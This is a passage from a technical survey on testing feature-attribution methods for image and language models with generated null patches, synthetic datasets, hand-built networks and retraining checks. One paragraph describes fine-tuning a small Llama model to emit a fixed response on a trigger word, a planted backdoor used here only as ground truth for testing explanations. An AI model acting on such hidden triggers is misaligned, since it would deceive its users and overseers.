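GradCAM++ may do better on photographs than its null-patch score suggests, because the test fixes a patch's effect on the output but not how the network produces that effect. Suppose a null patch raises one grid with weight $+1$ by 5, and another with weight $-1$ by 5. The effects cancel, and GradCAM correctly gives the patch a score of $5 - 5 = 0$. But GradCAM++ counts only positive gradients when it computes its weights, so it ignores the second grid and gives the patch a positive score from the first. The optimiser is likely to create such cancellations, whereas an irrelevant object in a photograph may not change either grid. To check this explanation, a tester can sum the positive and negative contributions separately at the positions under the null patch.

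### What tests on photographs show

Zhang and McMillan ran the insertion and deletion tests with five of the nine methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows their ResNet50 results alongside the null-patch scores from 2022.

| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | Insertion, photographs (higher is better) | Deletion, photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
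| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.553 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.257 | 0.125 |

Insertion ranks the first three methods above the last two, as the null patches do, but deletion ranks the last two higher. Because these tests on photographs disagree, they don't establish whether the results on generated inputs hold for natural ones. Integrated gradients has the best deletion score here but had the worst among the methods that Khakzar's group compared in 2021.

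GradCAM and GradCAM++ are nearly tied on photographs, though they differed by a factor of three on the null patches. The gap may be peculiar to generated inputs, as the cancellation argument suggests, or these photographs may be unable to reveal it. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and these tests explain the network's top prediction, so a method that marks the main object regardless of the class being explained would still do well. Detecting that fault would require photographs with a second object.

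Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested class sensitivity on photographs by applying each method to competing classes for the same image. Many widely used methods gave nearly identical maps for the different classes, across several convolutional networks and datasets. Identical maps may be correct for a photograph, but they can't be correct in the 2022 design with one patch and two outputs, where seven of the nine methods still scored 0.68 or worse. The two results support each other, because the 2025 test used natural images and the 2022 test used generated inputs for which identical maps would be wrong.

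### Patches found with gradients

Khakzar and colleagues generated their patches by following the network's gradients, which several of the methods under test also use. This can bias the comparison, as an example with two one-pixel patches shows:

$$A(p,q) = 10 - 10(1-p)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

For each patch, 0 means the canvas and 1 means the finished patch. A is 0 on the canvas and with $q$ alone, and 10 with $p$ alone and with both, so $q$ is null because adding the finished $q$ never changes A. Yet at $(1,1)$ the gradient is 0 for $p$ and $-2$ for $q$, so a gradient map assigns all its attribution to the null patch.

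The way the tester generated the patches could produce this result. An optimiser that maximises A stops when changing $p$ no longer raises A, which is where the gradient with respect to $p$ is zero. The gradient with respect to $q$ need not be zero, because the penalty $[A(p,q)-A(p)]^2$ is flat as soon as the two outputs agree, however steeply A depends on $q$. There is no reason to expect an object in a photograph to be at a peak of the logit, so the gradient could do better on photographs.

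The effect is probably weaker for real patches, because the optimiser may stop early, the deep image prior restricts which changes it can make, and a peak in a ReLU network is often a sharp corner where the gradient is not zero. Holding A at a constant $c$ avoids the problem, because the loss $(A-c)^2$ is flat once A reaches $c$, whatever the slope of A. Khakzar and colleagues do not state which of the two losses they used for the null-patch experiment.

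The bias can also favour gradient-based methods. If the network responds to a pattern only through units that are inactive on a noise canvas, the gradient there doesn't reveal the pattern, and the optimiser may never find it. The test then leaves out features that gradients fail to reveal.

### Getting patches another way

The quickest check is to change the regulariser. The tester generates patches for the same pairs of classes with total variation instead of the deep image prior, and checks whether the methods rank in the same order. This changes the style of the patches but may not make them more natural. When Geirhos and colleagues turned off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling in their optimisation, the images looked substantially different, but their classifier recognised them as artificial just as accurately.

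A random search would remove the dependence on gradients. It repeatedly changes a patch at random, runs the network, and keeps the changes that reduce the loss. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, which is a lot for random search, but the tester could search over an 8 by 8 grid of colours (192 values) and enlarge it. The target for A should again be a constant, since a random search that maximises A would also end near a peak.

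To make more natural patches, the tester could use a generator trained on photographs. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate its training data, to make inputs for testing how stable attributions are. Like the 2022 test, its test is meant to expose weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network. To make patches this way, the tester would keep the generator's weights fixed and search over its inputs. The search could find only the kinds of patterns that the generator had learned to make.

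The strongest check uses patches cut from photographs:

1. Cut 1,000 squares from photographs of class A and 1,000 from photographs of class B.
2. Paste each square alone on the canvas and run the network. With the bare canvas, this takes 2,001 runs.
3. Keep the A squares that raise A enough, and the B squares that raise B without changing A.
4. Run the network on pairs of the remaining squares, and keep the pairs in which adding the B square leaves A unchanged.

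If 200 A squares and 50 B squares pass step 3, the tester has to run 10,000 pairs instead of a million. Every pair that passes step 4 is a valid null-patch image found without gradients or a regulariser. If the attribution methods rank in the same order on these images as on generated patches, the unusual internal routes probably don't explain the original results. The tester should compare patches with similar effects on the output, because squares from photographs will often have weaker effects than optimised ones and so be less likely to mislead a method.

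### Overlap and context

Even a square cut from a photograph, when placed alone on noise, is unlike a feature in a photograph. Large, separate patches especially favour methods that produce coarse maps, such as GradCAM. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grids of a ResNet have only 7 by 7 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. GradCAM can tell apart two patches on opposite sides of the canvas because they fall on different positions. In a photograph, a dog's collar and the fur around it may share a position, in which case GradCAM has to give them about the same credit. Methods that score individual pixels don't have this limit. A tester can find the limit by shrinking the patches and moving them closer together until GradCAM stops separating them.

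Real features also depend on each other. A network might use a leaf as evidence for "butterfly" only when something on it has wings. The null-patch design excludes such interactions from the four measured outputs, so it cannot show how well a method divides credit when features interact. Using a photograph as the canvas, with new patches made for it, would restore some context.

### What a pass is worth

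A method that satisfies its axioms perfectly, on both photographs and generated inputs, may still be unable to answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for questions about small changes, such as whether raising a loan applicant's income slightly would raise the chance of approval. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. Here "linear" means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the entire output.

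Two functions of one feature show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

$$f(x) = 2x, \qquad g(x) = \min(6x,\; 4-2x)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 2 in both cases. But near $x=1$, raising $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether raising $x$ would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the argument to sums over many features.

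The general theorem states that for any behaviour near the input, and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its score. This limits any rule that uses only the score to decide whether a model has a particular local behaviour. If the rule detects the behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, it also gives a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some model without it. A rule that ignored the score and answered at random would do just as well.

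The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, for which the common methods give correct answers.

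The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, they analyse the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and the input at 1. For a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they tell us less about whole regions.

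They also prove that the gradient measures sensitivity correctly if the changes are small enough. The gradient was one of the worst methods on null patches, but passing that test is evidence only about removal. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the user is asking about a small change or about removal.

Passing several axioms at once may also mean less than it seems to. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) together force a method's scores to equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is bounded by the function's curvature. For a linear function, every such method gives the same scores. The paper extends the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the corners, but the bound is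 not very informative for these networks, because the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the smoothing gets finer.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also warn that simple local versions of Sensitivity(b) lead to contradictions. The saturating patches are an example. If a method had to give zero to any patch whose removal leaves the output for this image unchanged, both saturating patches would get zero, but completeness requires their scores to add up to $c$. The null-player axiom avoids the contradiction because it requires a zero score only for patches that add nothing to any coalition, and each saturating patch raises the output when it is alone.

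*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being models that perform about equally well but use the features differently. This limit can therefore affect users who expect an explanation to hold after retraining, but it cannot show up in a test on one fixed network.

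Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A question about removal takes only two runs if the user can specify a region and its replacement, and the heatmap is then needed only to suggest which regions to try.

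### Transformers and language models

The procedure does not require a convolutional network. Khakzar and colleagues state that any model will do as long as the optimiser can meet the conditions, and the black-image result for DeiT-Small suggests that the optimiser can control a transformer's outputs just as easily. An image transformer cuts its input into small squares called tokens, and the tester should align the patches with these squares so that removing a patch replaces whole tokens. The black-image experiment, which was designed to expose a flaw in the insertion test, seems to be the closest anyone has come to running the 2022 test on a transformer.

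Researchers still mostly test attribution for language models on existing text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces the highest-scoring sentences in a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, so that grammar indicates which word should matter. Replacing sentences has the same weakness as deletion on images. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether corrupting tokens measures their importance or only how well the model handles unnatural text. The agreement test assumes that the model follows the grammar as a person would. A generated "null phrase" would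 avoid both problems, but nobody seems to have made one.

The main obstacle is that text is discrete, so an optimiser can't change a word slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how the output would change if those numbers changed a little, but usually no token matches the changed numbers. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient, therefore uses the gradient only to list promising replacement tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.

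In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) wrote that nobody had yet succeeded in optimising inputs to activate chosen parts of a language model, and they extended the approach to do this with reasonably fluent text. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for short prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They found that success depended heavily on the starting text, and that prompts optimised side by side often ended with very different results. Their method starts with a search that uses no gradients, then alternates between gradient-guided and other replacements in the prompt. It did better than earlier methods and took about 80 seconds per run.

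Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *ContextBench* that such searches get stuck because changing one token at a time may never lead to a better text if several tokens have to change together. The problem would be worse for a null phrase, which has to raise one output while holding another constant in two coalitions, because each replacement changes all of these outputs abruptly. A vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens gives around $10^{54}$ ten-token phrases, so suitable ones very probably exist, but the optimiser can't approach them gradually.

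Optimised text, like optimised images, can also produce an output in an unusual way. In one task set by Graham and colleagues, a story says that economic experts found a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound", and the optimiser is allowed to rewrite one sentence to make "rash" more likely. It produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which makes "rash" more likely through the word's medical meaning. An attribution method that credits "shingles" would be right about this text, but that would be little evidence of how it handles an ordinary story about a careless politician.

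A tester who only wants to refute an axiom can avoid the search by optimising the lists of numbers directly, without requiring them to match any token. The language model computes an output for these inputs too, so a counterexample among them is valid for any method that scores the same numbers. No user could type such an input, so the result would be even further from normal use than one obtained with patches on noise.

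Screening is more promising for results that apply to ordinary text. The tester can write or collect many sentences, insert them in a prompt alone and in pairs, and keep those that meet the conditions, as with squares cut from photographs. A sentence fits into a prompt much more naturally than a square fits onto a noise canvas, and many irrelevant sentences should be nearly null without any optimisation. The tester still has to choose how to represent a sentence's absence. Deleting the sentence shifts the position of every token after it, while replacing it with filler tokens keeps the positions but may itself affect the output.

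## Other ways to know the right answer, and when to use them

With a generated input, a tester knows what each patch does to the output but nothing else about the network. To know more, the tester can train a network on data designed so that only certain parts of an image carry information, or set a network's weights by hand so that anyone can work out what it computes. Both approaches can give a right answer for single objects or pixels, but neither tests the classifier a user wants explained. Two older tests work with any classifier but don't provide a right answer. One retrains the classifier after removing the top-ranked pixels, and the other replaces its weights with random numbers.

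### Designing the data

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Each scene comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A network trained on similar scenes answers the question, and the attribution map for its answer should mark the sphere. Asking about another object changes the correct map but not the image, much as choosing another output does with generated patches.

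The rendering software supplies a mask of the sphere's exact pixels. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is 0.75 if the sphere covers 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 pixels with the highest attribution are on it.

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. On those answers, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, guided backpropagation 0.58 and the gradient 0.49. GradCAM was one of the two worst methods, although it did best overall in the 2022 experiments. The network's design may explain much of this difference. Its later layers compare pairs of image positions, so a grid can matter at one position and not at another, but GradCAM gives each grid a single weight averaged over all positions. Arras and colleagues say this averaging dilutes the gradient. A ResNet's output already averages each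 grid, so GradCAM loses nothing by averaging there, and its good results may depend on that design.

The scores are also higher than a user should expect, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best results. A user has no masks to guide those choices. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with an average grey one.

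The design assumes that the network uses the object in the question to answer it. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer reliably only by using that object. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these questions, which suggests that the network uses the object for other questions too. The check is slightly circular, since it relies on attribution maps to show which parts of the image the network used. For questions that count or compare objects, they had to define three alternative masks, because it is unclear which objects the answer depends on.

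Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show how badly the assumption can fail. They trained a network on just two images, one for each class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network reached 100% accuracy. It still classified both images correctly when given only the objects near the edges, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, when given only the central objects. A mask of the intended features would include the central objects, so an attribution method that correctly ignored them would be penalised. Two images constrain a network far less than CLEVR's 70,000 training scenes do, but high accuracy can't rule out a shortcut in either case.

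Measuring which parts of an image the network uses is safer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues of cartoon birds with separate parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The training images include birds with parts missing, so the network has been trained on birds without wings. The tester removes the wings and takes the fall in the output as their true contribution. This works even if the network is inaccurate or relies on the wrong parts.

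Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to silhouettes of the birds, to time series (the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline), and to tables of numbers. On the silhouettes, all six methods had similarity scores between 0.29 and 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME, which switches segments of the image on and off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs, scored lowest. But on a measure of whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME's segments separate the bird from the background, even though it often assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird.

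The right answer in this framework also depends on how the tester defines removal. For the tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered one number by a hundredth of its range. The gradient then scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64, as expected, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. For the birds, they removed one part at a time, so redundant parts, like the Persian cat's ears and whiskers, count as irrelevant. A method that splits the credit between such parts therefore scores lower.

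A tester can also restrict the form of the model. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) trained models that add up separate functions of a few features each, so each function's contribution is its term in the sum. When a term depended on two features, they compared it with the total of the method's scores for both, so they didn't have to decide how to split it. On real tabular data, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was almost exact, with a cosine distance of at most 0.003 from the right answer. LIME's distance ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On 2,000 synthetic models, every method got worse as the interactions involved more features, so these methods may also do poorly on ordinary networks, where interactions are pervasive.

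### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues went further and built a network without training it. Their images contain patches of several colours on a background of (20, 20, 20), a very dark grey, where the three numbers are the red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. To do this, it needs units that recognise an exact number, which they made from ReLUs:

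$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds up the three matching detectors and subtracts 2:

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\bigr)$$

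Only an exact match in all three values gives 1. Later layers count the matching pixels, and this count is the logit for orange. Every orange pixel therefore contributes equally to the logit. Pixels of the other patch colours lower the probability of "orange" through the softmax, so an attribution map for the probability should give them negative scores.

Zhang and colleagues score each map on precision (the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it marks the relevant pixels, after its largest value is scaled to 1). A method passes if the F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5. This threshold is arbitrary, and one bright pixel can decide the result. If a map gives 1 to a single relevant pixel, 0.3 to all the other relevant pixels and nothing to the background, its precision is perfect, but its recall is about 0.3 and its F1 about 0.46, which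 is below the threshold.

Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour. This mostly confirms that the baseline has to suit the question being asked.

DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its scores, but failed when they used only the positive or only the negative scores. It found the coloured patches but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. This fits its result on the null patches, where it credited both patches about equally. It seems to detect that a network responds to a region, but not how that response affects the chosen output. GradCAM, IBA and extremal perturbation passed for positive contributions, though extremal perturbation had low precision.

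The paper also criticises the 2022 framework, even though Khakzar is an author of both. It objects that nobody knows which parts of a generated patch contribute, or how, and groups the framework with others that do not guarantee that the network uses the intended features. The objection is right about single pixels, but the null-patch design treats each patch as one feature. The objection therefore rules out grading a map pixel by pixel within a patch but still allows comparing the totals of two patches.

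The weakness of hand-set weights is that no trained network looks like this. On the straight path from the background colour to orange, the detector above stays at zero for the first 99.7%, because it responds only when all three values are almost exact. Integrated gradients with 50 steps could easily miss the rise. A trained network would probably respond more gradually, so a failure here might be weak evidence about ordinary use.

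The advantage is that the tester can add a fault and watch its effect. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers through random connections. This imitates a trained network's unpredictable reaction to unfamiliar images. They then ranked the attribution methods by common tests and compared each ranking with the one from the known answers, where a rank correlation of 1 means complete agreement:

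| Test | Without the unseen-data effect | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The exact numbers are rough because so few methods were ranked. But the insertion ranking no longer correlated with the true ranking at all, which directly supports the old criticism that such tests do not separate the effect of an important pixel from the effect of an unnatural image.

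*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea in the way programmers use unit tests, with small networks that each have one behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a logical AND, or a feature that cancels another. One network's output depends on a feature whose value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives that feature no credit, and this method had a mean squared error of 11.9, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had an error of zero.

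The most useful result was the discovery of a fault in Captum, a widely used library. In one network, some features add the same amount to every logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution when it explains a probability, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the DeepLIFT paper recommends for logits but Captum applied to probabilities. Applying it to the logits brought the error to zero.

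Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. On the task with cancelling features, the error of integrated gradients was about three times as high on the handmade network (0.175) as on the trained one (0.060), probably because of the handmade network's design, which concentrates each cancellation in a few units whose gradient is then zero.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, so the trigger word should get the credit. Removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. Training a behaviour into a model gives a known answer only if the training works. On a version that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

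### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images. The tester computes an attribution map for every image in the dataset, overwrites the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the maps found the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

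Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found that negative scores distort the test. Removing the pixels with the highest scores first leaves those with the most negative scores until last, and these often lie on the object. Their example applies integrated gradients to a photograph of a kite. The pixels left after 90% are removed still trace the kite, so the new network can learn from them.

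Part of a kite can correctly get a negative score for "kite" when a method explains the probability. Suppose a network has only two classes, and some fur adds 1 to the logit for "husky" and 3 to the logit for "wolf". Without the fur, the logits are 4 and 1, and the probability of "husky" is 0.95. With it, they are 5 and 4, and the probability is 0.73. The fur therefore deserves a negative score for "husky", even though it is strong evidence that the picture shows some kind of dog. Explaining the logit instead would give the fur a positive score and remove this cause of the distortion, but some negative scores have other causes.

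As remedies, Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so that a good map leads to high accuracy. Under the original test, the gradient, a smoothed gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than random on three small datasets. When the top pixels were kept, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets.

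That ranking is also part of the argument for the new test, because Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would do best. Judging a test by whether it favours the expected method is risky, since we need tests because theory may not hold in practice. It did not hold for Swin, an image transformer, where integrated gradients was barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects cancel along the method's path, and give the example of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with the baseline at $(0,0)$, where both features get zero attribution. But any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, including the exact Shapley value, must give both features zero here, so the example doesn't show a fault in the path.

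Retraining also changes the network. If the original classifier did not use the background, the new one may learn to use it, and the map will then score worse for leaving it out. To limit this, Cai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the original network. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They also trained a network on shuffled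 labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and guided backpropagation still marked most of each handwritten digit.

A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help anyone debug a network. But the randomisation check works poorly as a ranking because, like the overlap score, it favours noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* proves that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. It also shows that a correct map should not change completely. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a patch of lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get zero both before and after randomising $g$. In a ResNet, where connections skip over layers, randomising a single layer can leave the logits largely unchanged.

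The signs of the scores matter here too. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised more of the network's layers, the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores from integrated gradients fell to zero almost at once, but an outline of the bird was still visible after many layers. Anyone who looked only at absolute values would conclude that the method did not depend on the weights.

The choice of task can also decide the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed. With a single object on a plain background, even a random network may respond mainly to the object, so similar maps do not prove a fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe some newer versions of the test that randomise from the bottom up or average the maps over noisy copies of the input. Averaging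 should reduce the advantage of noise.

### Checking the scores themselves

Known answers can also show which evaluation scores are reliable. For *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues made images of circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so a network could not use the background to tell the classes apart. They compared the maps from ten attribution methods with the true shapes, then calculated which scores agreed best with that comparison.

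Average Drop, a popular score, agreed least with the true shapes. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses, so a map that marks everything gets a perfect score. ADCC, a combined score, penalises large maps, but a map of 0.5 everywhere except for two pixels still scored well. ROAD removes pixels from both ends of the ranking and fills the gaps by blending in their surroundings, and such maps correctly scored low on it. ARCC, a new combination that includes ROAD, agreed best with the true shapes and was about level with ROAD on FunnyBirds.

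The edge example undermines an assumption that this study relies on. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from an accuracy of about 99% that their networks use the shapes. It is therefore reasonable to penalise maps that credit the background, but a network may recognise a triangle from one corner. If a network uses a quarter of the triangle's pixels and a map marks exactly those, the map's cosine similarity to the full triangle is only 0.5, while a map that wrongly marks the whole triangle scores 1.

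In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in general to using a fixed answer for each image, because it stays the same whichever model is being explained. They also object to scores that perturb the input, because these share the assumptions of attribution methods that do the same. They instead check how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data. Generated inputs meet the first objection, because the tester measures the answer on the network itself. They don't meet the second, because measuring the effect of removing parts of the input favours methods built on removal. This is a fair objection to calling the winner the best method in general, but it has less force if the user wants to know about the effect of removal.

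### Combining tests and choosing between them

Suppose a tester generates patches that are null for a probability, and Captum's DeepLIFT gives them 30% of the credit. This test cannot show whether the software or the method is the cause. The unit test on a network with ten inputs reveals the misplaced normalisation, but that fault may not matter on an ImageNet classifier. So the tester corrects the code, confirms that the error on the small network is now zero, and runs the generated images again. If the credit falls to 5%, the software was the main problem. If it falls only to 27%, the software fault had little effect here, and the tester should look for the cause in the method.

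The choice of test depends mainly on the question, and the cheap tests are worth running first.

| Question | Test | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing this region of this photograph change the output? | Replace the region and run the network again | Two runs | The answer depends on the replacement, and the altered image may be unfamiliar |
| Does the software compute the right scores and signs? | Networks with hand-set weights | Design work once, then very little | Trained networks may behave differently |
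| Does the map depend on what the network learned? | Randomise the weights | A few maps per image, no training | Noise passes easily, so it cannot rank methods |
| Do equivalent networks get the same map? | Rewrite the network and compare | One rewrite, two maps per image | Both maps can be wrong in the same way |
| Does the method credit regions that have no effect on this network's output? | Generated inputs | Many optimisation steps per image, no training | The images are unlike photographs |
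| Does the method pick out the relevant object among several? | Synthetic dataset with masks | Rendering a dataset and training a network | The network may not use the intended features |
| Do the scores match the effect of removing familiar parts? | Synthetic dataset that includes missing parts | The same, with extra training images | It covers only specially trained networks, and removing one part at a time misses redundant ones |
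| Do the top-ranked pixels hold enough information for the task? | Keep the top pixels and retrain | Maps for much of the dataset and repeated training | The retrained network is not the one the user wants explained |
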